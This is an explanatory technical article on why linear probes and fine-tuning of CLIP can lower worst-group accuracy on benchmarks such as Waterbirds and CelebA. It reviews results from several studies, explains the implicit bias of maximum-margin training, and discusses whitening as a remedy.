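# Adapting CLIP without losing its worst-served groups: linear probes, contrastive adapters, fine-tuning and weight interpolation

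## CLIP classifiers, groups and worst-group accuracy

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and can sort images into categories without training examples of them. The user supplies the category names, and the model picks the name that best fits each image. People who have their own labelled images usually train a classifier on CLIP's output or retrain CLIP itself, which tends to raise average accuracy. But when an incidental feature usually accompanies a category in the training data, such as water behind most of the ducks, this training can also sharply reduce accuracy on images that break the pattern, sometimes below that of CLIP without the extra training.

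### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each text. These vectors, called embeddings, all have the same number of dimensions, so one can compare an image with a text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

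CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The model has to match each image to its text among all the texts in the batch, and each text to its image. The loss is the mean of the cross-entropy losses for the two directions. Lowering it raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the roughly one billion mismatched ones. This objective doesn't separate the subject of a picture from its surroundings. Captions often mention both, so matching is easier if the embedding of a duck on a lake encodes the lake as well as the duck.

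Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, which differ in the image encoder. Most experiments on group accuracy use ResNet-50, a convolutional network, or ViT-L/14, a larger Vision Transformer. Training the largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256 GPUs, so nearly everyone else starts from the weights that OpenAI released.

To classify images with no task training, one puts each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and runs the prompt through the text encoder. The result is the class embedding. For an image x and a class c, let s_c be the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the class embedding of c. The probability that the model assigns to c is then

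p(c | x) = exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

where the sum runs over all the classes and τ is a positive number, the temperature. This is a softmax of the similarities divided by the temperature, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues learned τ during training, from a starting value of 0.07, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. With τ at 0.01, small differences count for a lot: if an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "waterbird" and 0.23 to "landbird", the model puts 88% on waterbird. The temperature does not change which class comes out on top, so zero-shot accuracy does not depend on it. It starts to matter when someone trains through the formula.

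The zero-shot rule is a linear classifier whose weights are the class embeddings. The text encoder produces these weights from the class names, whereas ordinary training would fit them to labelled images. On the ImageNet object-recognition benchmark, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

The wording of the prompt affects the result, and researchers tune it. Zhang and Ré (*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, 2022) tried several templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. A zero-shot result chosen this way depends on some group labels from the validation data, although it uses no training images.

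Training can change a CLIP classifier in four places. A linear probe replaces the class embeddings with weights fitted to labelled examples and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. An adapter keeps the class embeddings and passes the frozen image embedding through a small network, usually of two layers, before comparing it with them. Prompt learning freezes both encoders and trains the text encoder's input vectors, which replace a hand-written prompt. Full fine-tuning updates the weights of the CLIP encoder.

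### Groups and the gap

Most work on this problem takes its definitions from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but doesn't define it, such as the background behind a bird. A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of that attribute. Two classes and two backgrounds therefore make four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land.

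Write a_g for the share of group g that a classifier gets right, and w_g for the weight of that group in the data, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

average accuracy = Σ_g w_g × a_g

worst-group accuracy = the smallest a_g

gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

Zhang and Ré describe a classifier as group robust when it is accurate on average and its gap is small. The gap is not much use by itself, since a classifier that is right half the time on every group has a gap of zero. The worst group is whichever group a given classifier is least accurate on, so if training raises worst-group accuracy from 40% to 60%, the two figures may be for different groups.

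Group robustness differs from the robustness that made CLIP well known. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy when the whole test set came from a different source. In the group setting, every group appears in the training, validation and test data, but in uneven proportions. Zero-shot CLIP has never trained on those proportions, but it can still have a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy because of what it learned from internet data.

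### Waterbirds, and what an average hides

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to have a known misleading correlation between bird type and background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the class is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious attribute is gender. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of every group in both datasets.

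| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
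| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |

A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water and "landbird" otherwise, correctly labels the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 3,498 landbirds on land. These make up 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so its average accuracy is 95.0%. It mislabels all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy is zero and its gap is 95 points. A second classifier that recognises the birds themselves, with 90% accuracy in each of the four groups, has an average accuracy five points lower, but its worst-group accuracy is 90% and it has no gap.

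Trained networks are rarely that crude, but they can also do well on average and poorly on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (not a CLIP model) on Waterbirds by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training examples. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the same method gave 94.8% and 41.1%.

Those Waterbirds averages depend on how the groups are weighted, because the test set has different group proportions from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. On the raw test set, the background-only classifier would score exactly 50%. To estimate accuracy on data like the training data, they weight the four test-set group accuracies by the training shares in the table,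 which gives the background-only classifier 95.0%. Failing on every waterbird on land lowers the plain test average by 11.1 points and the reweighted one by 1.2.

Papers do not always make clear which average they report. You et al. describe theirs as an average over all classes in the test set. But for a CLIP Vision Transformer trained with ERM, they report 97.60% on average and 57.91% on the worst group, and that average is too high to be a plain test average. Each Waterbirds group makes up at least 11.1% of the test images, so a group at 57.91% limits the plain average to 95.3%. They presumably also reweighted to the training proportions. The same check rules out a plain average for several of the classifiers that Zhang and Ré trained on ViT-L/14 embeddings. A Waterbirds average in the high nineties therefore mostly reflects accuracy on the two common groups, which carry 95% of the weight.

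The balanced validation set also makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. Researchers use it to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that these choices would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set held out from a skewed dataset.

### CelebA and the other benchmarks

CelebA labels the person in each portrait as male or not, and the group "blond men" contains the images labeled both blond and male. Zhang and Ré caution that the gender labels reflect how people were identified when the dataset was built and may be outdated.

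The correlation in CelebA is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. Only 5.7% of blond people in the training set are men, but non-blond people divide almost evenly between men and women. A classifier that used only gender, answering "blond" for every woman, would be right on just 55% of the training images, compared with 85% for one that never answered "blond". The shortcut to worry about is therefore subtler than in Waterbirds. The classifier uses hair color, but requires stronger evidence to call a man blond than to call a woman blond.

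CelebA results for blond men are also noisy because the test set has only 180 such images, so each image changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% on this group, the 95% margin of error is about five points either way. Averaging over several training runs does not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same images. A lead of two or three points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another.

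Three more benchmarks come up in the CLIP experiments, and their groups do not all depend on a misleading attribute.

BREEDS Living-17, from Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry's *BREEDS* (2020), has 17 broad classes of living things taken from ImageNet, such as ape and bear, with four subclasses in each. The original test was to train on some subclasses and classify others. Zhang and Ré instead treat every subclass as a group and include them all in training. They write that they added only 5% of the images from the held-out subclasses, but the group sizes they list range from 1,009 to 1,076, which looks more like a full share for each subclass. They treat the dataset as their balanced case.

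Zhang and Ré made CIFAR-10.02 by combining CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, two sets of small images with the same ten classes. Each group is one class from one of the two sources, and the groups range from 431 to 4,039 images.

FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use. Its five groups are world regions and don't depend on the category. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues adapted it from an earlier dataset in *WILDS* (2020) and note that Africa and Oceania have the fewest examples. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy is generally lowest in Africa, although Oceania has the fewest training images. Results also depend on the test period. The standard test images date from 2016 to 2018, after the training images, but Zhang and Ré also test on images from the training years, which removes the effect of time from the comparison between regions.

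## When linear probes fall below zero-shot accuracy

Zhang and Ré compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes trained on the same frozen embeddings. They trained each probe by ERM with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using class labels but no group labels, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They used group labels on the validation set to choose the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy.

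| Encoder | Dataset | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, probe | Change | Average, zero-shot | Average, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | −28.7 | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | −62.1 | 81.9% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 6.0% | 53.3% | +47.3 | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 51.3% | +12.2 | 69.9% | 77.7% |
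| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 25.7% | 65.9% | +40.2 | 87.3% | 97.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 62.1% | 28.3% | −33.8 | 71.9% | 94.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | 4.0% | 84.0% | +80.0 | 86.6% | 98.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10.02 | 72.0% | 87.5% | +15.5 | 93.2% | 96.1% |

Linear probes had higher average accuracy than zero-shot classification in all eight comparisons, so choosing by average accuracy alone would have favored the probe every time. But worst-group accuracy fell in three of them: Waterbirds with ResNet-50, and CelebA with both encoders.

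The smallest of the three drops is 29 points, which is too large to be explained by chance. With ResNet-50, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 0.3 points on CelebA. The CelebA test set has few blond men, which adds a margin of error of less than seven points at these accuracies.

### Who loses on CelebA

The two CelebA classifiers do badly on different groups. With ResNet-50, the probe's worst group, at 11.9% accuracy, must be blond men. Blond women, the next smallest group, make up 12% of the test images, so an accuracy that low on them would keep the average below 90%. The probe therefore correctly classifies about 21 of the 180 blond men in the test set.

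Zero-shot CLIP's worst group on CelebA is not the blond men. Its worst-group accuracy is 74.0%, and the test set has 180 blond men, so no whole number of correct answers gives that figure (133 would be 73.9%, and 134 would be 74.4%). Most of its errors are people who are not blond but whom it calls blond. Its average is 18 points short of 100, and errors on blond people account for less than four of those points, because blond people are 13% of the test set and no group's accuracy is below 74.0%. The classifier must therefore call at least one in six of the people who are not blond blond. The probe cuts that error to about one in twenty at most, which explains its higher average, but it misses nearly all the blond men.

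The fall in worst-group accuracy may therefore understate how much a group lost. Zero-shot accuracy on blond men was at least 74.0%, the minimum over all groups, so this group lost at least 62 points. For the same reason, a rise in worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret than a fall. When the minimum on Waterbirds rises from 25.7% to 65.9% with ViT-L/14, another group could have dropped from 90% to 70% without affecting either number.

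On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the probe's 93.5% and 7.9% come close to the 95.0% and zero of the background-only classifier.

### Where probes help

Living-17 has the largest gains, partly because zero-shot CLIP starts so low. It has to match every image to the name of a broad class, and for at least one subclass that name works very badly. When Zhang and Ré put group information into the prompts, zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% to 30.0% with ResNet-50 and from 4.0% to 48.0% with ViT-L/14. A probe has labelled examples of every subclass, so it doesn't depend on the name. These figures are rough. They move in steps of two points, which suggests test groups of 50 images, and the minimum over 68 such groups will tend to be lower than the true accuracy on the hardest subclass.

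With ResNet-50 embeddings, probes also raised worst-group accuracy on the study's three other image datasets. It rose from 6.0% to 32.0% on Nonliving-26, a companion to Living-17 made of objects; from 31.4% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10.001, a smaller relative of CIFAR-10.02; and from 10.5% to 21.6% on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS. The ResNet-50 probes therefore fell below zero-shot on two of the seven image datasets.

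Those two, Waterbirds and CelebA, are the only image datasets of the seven with a spurious attribute, and both have rare groups. Rare groups alone do not seem to be enough to push a probe below zero-shot accuracy. In CIFAR-10.02 the largest group is more than nine times the size of the smallest, and the probes still improved on zero-shot CLIP. The rare images there come from a different source, but the source doesn't suggest a wrong class the way a land background does for a waterbird. Almost every training image with a land background shows a landbird.

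This pattern comes from only two datasets, and one of the four relevant comparisons goes against it. On Waterbirds, the ViT-L/14 probe gained 40 points with the same 56 training examples of waterbirds on land as the ResNet-50 probe. The ViT-L/14 probe was more accurate but no more flexible. It had fewer weights, because ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 dimensions and ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024. The difference must lie in the embeddings, or in how well the training procedure suited them.

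### Two zero-shot baselines for one model

The zero-shot worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is less certain than it appears in the table. In their preprint, Zhang and Ré report 36.6% in the main results and 49.8% in an appendix, with average accuracies of 92.2% and 91.0% respectively. The main tables of the conference version also give 36.6%.

The second pair of numbers is probably a real zero-shot result, not a typo. It is identical to the result for WiSE-FT, which mixes the zero-shot weights with those of the probe. Zhang and Ré tuned the mixing proportion, and one option was to use no probe. They report that no mixture did better than zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, so the tuned mixture should be the zero-shot classifier, which scored 49.8%. They do not explain why the main table has a lower figure, but the most likely reason is a different prompt.

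A 13-point gap would not be unusual for a change in prompt wording. Prompts that mention the background, such as "a waterbird on a land background", raised the same model's worst-group accuracy to 55.9% and lowered its average accuracy to 87.8%. With ViT-L/14, they barely changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (from 25.7% to 27.4%). On CelebA, including group information in the prompt raised worst-group accuracy by ten points for ViT-L/14 and lowered it by three for ResNet-50.

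The choice of encoder matters as much. Zhang and Ré list one Waterbirds template for all the CLIP models, "This is a picture of a [class name]", but zero-shot worst-group accuracy ranges from 25.7% for ViT-L/14 to 47.0% for ViT-B/32, a smaller model with coarser image patches. ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 are at about 34%. A zero-shot figure for CLIP on Waterbirds therefore means little without the encoder and the prompt.

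The ResNet-50 probe's 7.9% is below all three baselines, 29 points under the lowest and 48 under the highest. The choice of baseline matters more for methods with modest reported gains, since a ten-point gain over 36.6% would still fall short of 49.8%.

The preprint's introduction also states that CLIP ResNet-50 classifies only 6.0% of the worst group correctly on CelebA, but the results tables list that figure for Living-17. The conference version gives the figure without naming the dataset.

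### How much depends on the training recipe

A linear probe's weights depend on the optimiser, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and when training stops. A solver that runs until the loss stops falling can produce a different classifier from an SGD run of fixed length. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, and early stopping both keep the weights small. This can leave the probe relying on whatever separates most of the training images.

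Zhang and Ré chose the probe's stopping point by worst-group accuracy, which worked in the probe's favour. Someone without group labels would probably stop at the best average accuracy instead, and might well get a lower worst-group accuracy.

The probe's learning rate may have been too low. They tried 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and list 0.001 for every dataset. Since that was the highest rate they tried, a higher one may have worked better. On Waterbirds, 100 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128 come to 3,800 updates at most, and the ResNet-50 probe's average accuracy of 93.5% is lower than predicting from the background alone would give. This suggests that the probe had not finished fitting its training data, although the published numbers are not enough to tell.

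Zhang and Ré also assigned each test image the class of its most similar training images. This method uses no optimiser, so it helps separate the effects of the training recipe from those of the data. With ResNet-50 embeddings, its worst-group accuracy was 19.4% on CelebA, far below the zero-shot 74.0%. On Waterbirds it was 39.9%, between the two zero-shot baselines and 32 points above the probe. An adapter trained with the same ordinary loss as the probe showed a similar split, with 36.1% on CelebA and 60.8% on Waterbirds.

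The CelebA result is better supported than the Waterbirds collapse because it appears with both encoders and persists with a different classifier. The Waterbirds collapse appears with one encoder and one kind of classifier, and different training settings might shrink it considerably.

The better Waterbirds results from the same ResNet-50 embeddings also mean that the embeddings contain more information about the birds than the probe used. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), offers some indirect support. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank picture and found that the embedding of the combined picture was roughly the average of the two images' separate embeddings. If a bird and its background combine in a similar way, a linear classifier could in principle respond to one and ignore the other. But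 Waterbirds images are harder to separate this way because the bird is pasted over the background, and the fit was loose even in the simpler case, with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 between the predicted and actual embeddings.

### Plain probes on other large encoders

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) were much more favourable to plain probes in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They used ERM to train linear classifiers on Waterbirds, with frozen embeddings from 18 network architectures, none of them CLIP models. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, on SWAG (a much larger collection of images labelled with hashtags), or on SWAG followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet. The best probe used ViT-H/14, the largest Vision Transformer they tested, trained on SWAG and then ImageNet. It reached 90.1% accuracy on the worst group and 95.2% overall.

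Four of the architectures appear with all three kinds of pretraining, which makes it possible to hold the network constant.

| Architecture | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |

Replacing ImageNet with SWAG as the pretraining data raises worst-group accuracy by roughly 10 to 16 points, and further training on ImageNet adds another 2 to 8. Model size has a much weaker effect when ImageNet is the only pretraining data. ResNet-50 reaches 69.7%, and ResNet-152, with three times as many layers, reaches 67.1%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that both capacity and the amount of pretraining data matter, but in their results capacity helps mainly with the larger dataset. ImageNet also contains dozens of bird species, so the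 last training stage is closer to the Waterbirds task than to most others.

This only partly fits the jump from 7.9% to 65.9% between CLIP's ResNet-50 and its ViT-L/14. Both encoders learned from the same 400 million pairs, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Oddly, a probe on an ImageNet ResNet-50 also does slightly better on the worst group than one on CLIP's ViT-L/14, and 62 points better than one on CLIP's ResNet-50. Some of that may come from the training settings, since Mehta and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.01, ten times the maximum in the CLIP experiments, with smaller batches and fewer epochs. We can't tell from these two studies how much is due to the embeddings and how much to the settings.

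They too selected their settings by worst-group accuracy, so the method needs group labels for tuning, though not for training. Their overall accuracy is the unweighted share of test images that the probe classifies correctly, so it isn't comparable to the reweighted averages in the CLIP results. The networks they tested have no text encoder and therefore no zero-shot accuracy. Their study shows that a plain probe can do well on Waterbirds, but not whether it can beat a zero-shot classifier, a comparison that is only possible for models like CLIP.

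### Zero-shot baselines in newer and larger models

Zero-shot baselines have also changed since 2022. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured the zero-shot accuracy of 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is a set of composite images, and the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car has an urban or rural background and an urban or rural object beside it, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are two spurious attributes and eight groups.

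Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, but the trend was weaker on the worst group of CelebA and almost absent on the worst group of UrbanCars. The rank correlations between performance and number of parameters were 0.68, 0.48 and 0.05, respectively (1 means the two orderings agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated). The correlations with the amount of training data were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41.

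Large models usually differ from small ones in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that share a family, training data, image resolution and patch size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, and the average gain was 2.6 points. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. They attribute the UrbanCars drop to scaling, but the data don't establish that. The 26 comparisons overlap because they are all the possible pairs within only 11 sets of models, and the individual changes on UrbanCars range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, so the average drop is compatible with no effect. The comparisons do support the conclusion that using a bigger model is not a safe way to protect the worst group.

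One reason may be that larger models are getting better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 for the group where background and object both match the type of car, but 0.16 for the group where both conflict with it.

The claim that model size is irrelevant in this setting also depends partly on how the prompts are worded. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with the 80 templates commonly used for ImageNet, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but statistically significant with 194 models.

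They also credit careful selection of the training data with gains of up to 25 points. The figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on a filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group, while models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. On CelebA the same models scored almost the same, at 78.0% and 77.7%. Another filtered set of two billion pairs, DFN-2B, does no better than the loosely filtered LAION-2B on UrbanCars and slightly worse on CelebA. Filtering can evidently help, but how much depends heavily on the filter and the benchmark.

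The 15 versions of Google's SigLIP 2 in the study by Sarridis and colleagues average 86.4% accuracy on CelebA's worst group with no task training, compared with 70.6% for models trained on OpenAI's original data. The study tested only zero-shot classification, so it doesn't show how probes on these encoders behave. But because zero-shot accuracy is now higher, a poor probe would lose more of it than with the first CLIP models. The ViT-L/14 probe that scored 28.3% on CelebA in 2022 was 34 points below zero-shot accuracy, and a probe with the same score on SigLIP 2 embeddings would be 58 points below the SigLIP 2 average.

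## Why an ordinary probe learns the background

An ordinary probe can miss information that the embeddings contain, because many different linear classifiers fit the training images about equally well. The one that ordinary training finds depends on the size of each group and on how much of the embeddings' variation comes from the background.

### How little a rare group counts in the loss

In the average loss that ERM minimises, each group's own average loss L_g counts in proportion to the group's share w_g of the training set:

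average loss = Σ_g w_g × L_g

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so they get 1.2% of the weight in the training loss. If every group starts with the same average loss, halving the loss on these 56 images lowers the total about as much as reducing it by 0.8% on the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

In logistic regression, each image contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Before training, p is one half for every image, so the 56 images supply 1.2% of the total, the same as their share of the training set.

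Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for the bird (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). All 4,795 images push the bird weight in the correct direction. For the background weight, 4,555 images push one way and 240 push the other, so the net push is 90% as strong as for the bird weight. If the background coordinate is ±2 instead of ±1, the background's contribution to the score grows 3.6 times as fast as the bird's, and the classifier at first gets every waterbird on land wrong.

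This imbalance shrinks during training. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99% on the 4,555 matching images and 10% on the 240 others. The 56 waterbirds on land then supply 19% of the total pull, because each matching image now contributes very little. The rarity of waterbirds on land therefore explains a failure early in training better than one that persists after long training.

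Giving the groups equal weight does not always solve the problem either. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) passed the Waterbirds images through a frozen ResNet-18, expanded the features with random projections and fitted a logistic regression in which every group had the same total weight. With 90 projections, the error on the worst group was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. They classified the rare training images perfectly but did worst on new images from the same groups, which suggests that they had memorised the rare examples.

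In simulated data, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the common groups were much bigger and the spurious attribute was easier to read from the data than the class. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise, larger models no longer did worse on the rare groups.

### Where logistic regression ends up

A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every image in it right. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers it further. What settles down is the direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent without a penalty on the weights converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the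 nearest training point. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, embeddings x_i and weights w, this classifier solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every image i

The quantity y_i (w · x_i) is the margin of image i. Group sizes do not appear in this problem, so reweighting the groups does not change the solution. The number of exceptions still matters, because each one adds a constraint, and a few constraints are easier to satisfy than many.

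Convergence is extremely slow, however. In the example with coordinates of ±1, the background weight levels off at about 1.5 (half the logarithm of 4,555/240), while the bird weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. A probe that stops after a few thousand updates may therefore be far from the maximum-margin solution. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) distinguish geometric skew, which affects the maximum-margin classifier itself, from statistical skew, which comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time.

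### Why high-variance directions are cheap

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show what the norm ‖w‖² favours. Subtract the mean from the embeddings and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors u_k are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the data along u_k. (Directions with no variance can be left out, since they don't affect any training score.) Now rescale the data to have variance 1 in every direction, and rescale the weights the opposite way:

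z_k = (u_k · x) / √λ_k

v_k = √λ_k × (u_k · w)

The two factors of √λ_k cancel in the product, so the scores stay the same:

w · x = Σ_k (u_k · w)(u_k · x) = Σ_k v_k z_k

In the norm they do not cancel. Since u_k · w = v_k / √λ_k,

‖w‖² = Σ_k (u_k · w)² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

Each z_k has variance 1, so v_k measures how much direction k moves the scores. The penalty for moving them by a given amount is 25 times smaller along a direction with variance 25 than along one with variance 1. If changes of background account for more of the variance than changes of bird, the probe incurs a smaller penalty by using the background.

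The argument does not require separable data or endless training. The loss often includes a penalty τ‖w‖², which becomes τ Σ_k v_k² / λ_k in the new coordinates, so a weight of a given size is again penalized less in a high-variance direction.

### A worked example

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding represents the bird and the second represents the background. The training set has two waterbirds on water, at (1, 2) and (1, 6), and two landbirds on land, at (−1, −2) and (−1, −6). The waterbird at (1, 6) has more water in its picture. The background coordinate has 20 times the variance of the bird coordinate.

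The weights (1, 0) use only the bird and give every image a margin of exactly 1, with a squared norm of 1. The maximum-margin solution is (0.2, 0.4), which gives margins of 1 and 2.6 with a squared norm of only 0.2. It gives a new waterbird on land at (1, −2) a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and so misclassifies it as a landbird.

If the training set also includes that waterbird on land and its mirror image, a landbird on water, the weights (0.2, 0.4) no longer separate the classes, and the maximum-margin solution becomes (1, 0). Nagarajan and colleagues point out that, in general, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background when there are two features and all four groups are present. A two-dimensional example therefore can't explain why probes fail on Waterbirds, where the training data includes all four groups.

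Real embeddings have hundreds of other coordinates. We can add a third one for some incidental detail of the two exceptional images, so that the waterbird on land is at (1, −2, 4), its mirror image is at (−1, 2, −4), and all the other images have a zero there. The maximum-margin weights are now (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with a squared norm of 1/3. They classify every training image correctly, but they get the two exceptions right only because of the incidental detail. A new waterbird on land without that detail, at (1, −2, 0), scores −1/3, so the probe classifies it as a landbird. This is a minimal example of the memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues observed.

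Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. They trained a maximum-margin classifier to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, using a high-dimensional representation of the digits that could separate the classes without colour, plus one coordinate for background colour. The more closely colour followed class in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the correlation at test time.

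### Whitening the embeddings

To fix this, Holstege and colleagues propose fitting the probe on the rescaled data z, a step known as whitening. All the λ_k become 1 and the discount disappears. Whitening needs no group labels and very little computation.

Whitening also discourages margins larger than necessary, because it makes the penalty, written in the original coordinates, proportional to the sum of the squared margins. In the worked example, the weights (1, 0, 0) give every image a margin of exactly 1, the smallest allowed, so the probe trained on whitened features uses them and classifies the new waterbird on land correctly. Standardising, which is more common and gives each coordinate unit variance, does not have this effect, because correlations between coordinates still leave some directions with more variance than others.

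Holstege and colleagues also prove a result for simulated data with more noise coordinates than training examples. In their main simulation, the background agrees with the class 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the class feature. With these settings, their formula gives a typical contribution to the score of 0.97 for the class feature and 0.02 for the background.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising, so standardising did about ten points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but the change was not significant on MultiNLI, a text task in which negation words are associated with one of the classes. For Waterbirds, the penalty was chosen without group labels, using accuracy averaged over the classes. The validation set was as skewed as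 the training set and had only 13 waterbirds on land, which is closer to real use than the balanced validation set in most Waterbirds experiments.

None of these results come from CLIP. For the main image results, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the skewed task data before fitting the probe. They did the same with a Vision Transformer pretrained by DINO, a method that uses no labels. The results were similar, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Fine-tuning on skewed data may increase the variance due to the background, so whitening might have more to correct in these fine-tuned models than in a frozen CLIP encoder. A separate test, which would take little compute, would be needed to show whether CLIP probes gain as much.

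Such a test would have to account for the number of training images. When it is close to the number of dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening scales them up into large, meaningless features. For CLIP's ResNet-50, that would be around 1,000 images. Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem with an estimator that adjusts the eigenvalues. Whitening also hurts the probe when the class accounts for the most variance, because it removes the advantage that high variance gives the right feature.

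### Why zero-shot classification escapes this bias

With two classes, the zero-shot classifier's weights are the difference between the two class embeddings. They don't depend on the training images, so the proportions of the groups in the training set can't affect them, and there is no norm to minimise.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compares linear probes trained on the usual Waterbirds with probes trained on a version in which every training image has the matching background. With a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the public LAION image-text data, the probe's worst-group accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.5% when the training data had no images with mismatched backgrounds. Zero-shot accuracy on the worst group was 51.3% in both cases because the test images were the same. The probe was therefore ten points better than zero-shot when the training data included a few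 mismatched images and 27 points worse when it included none. For SigLIP 2, the probe's worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% to 21.9%, compared with 50.9% for zero-shot.

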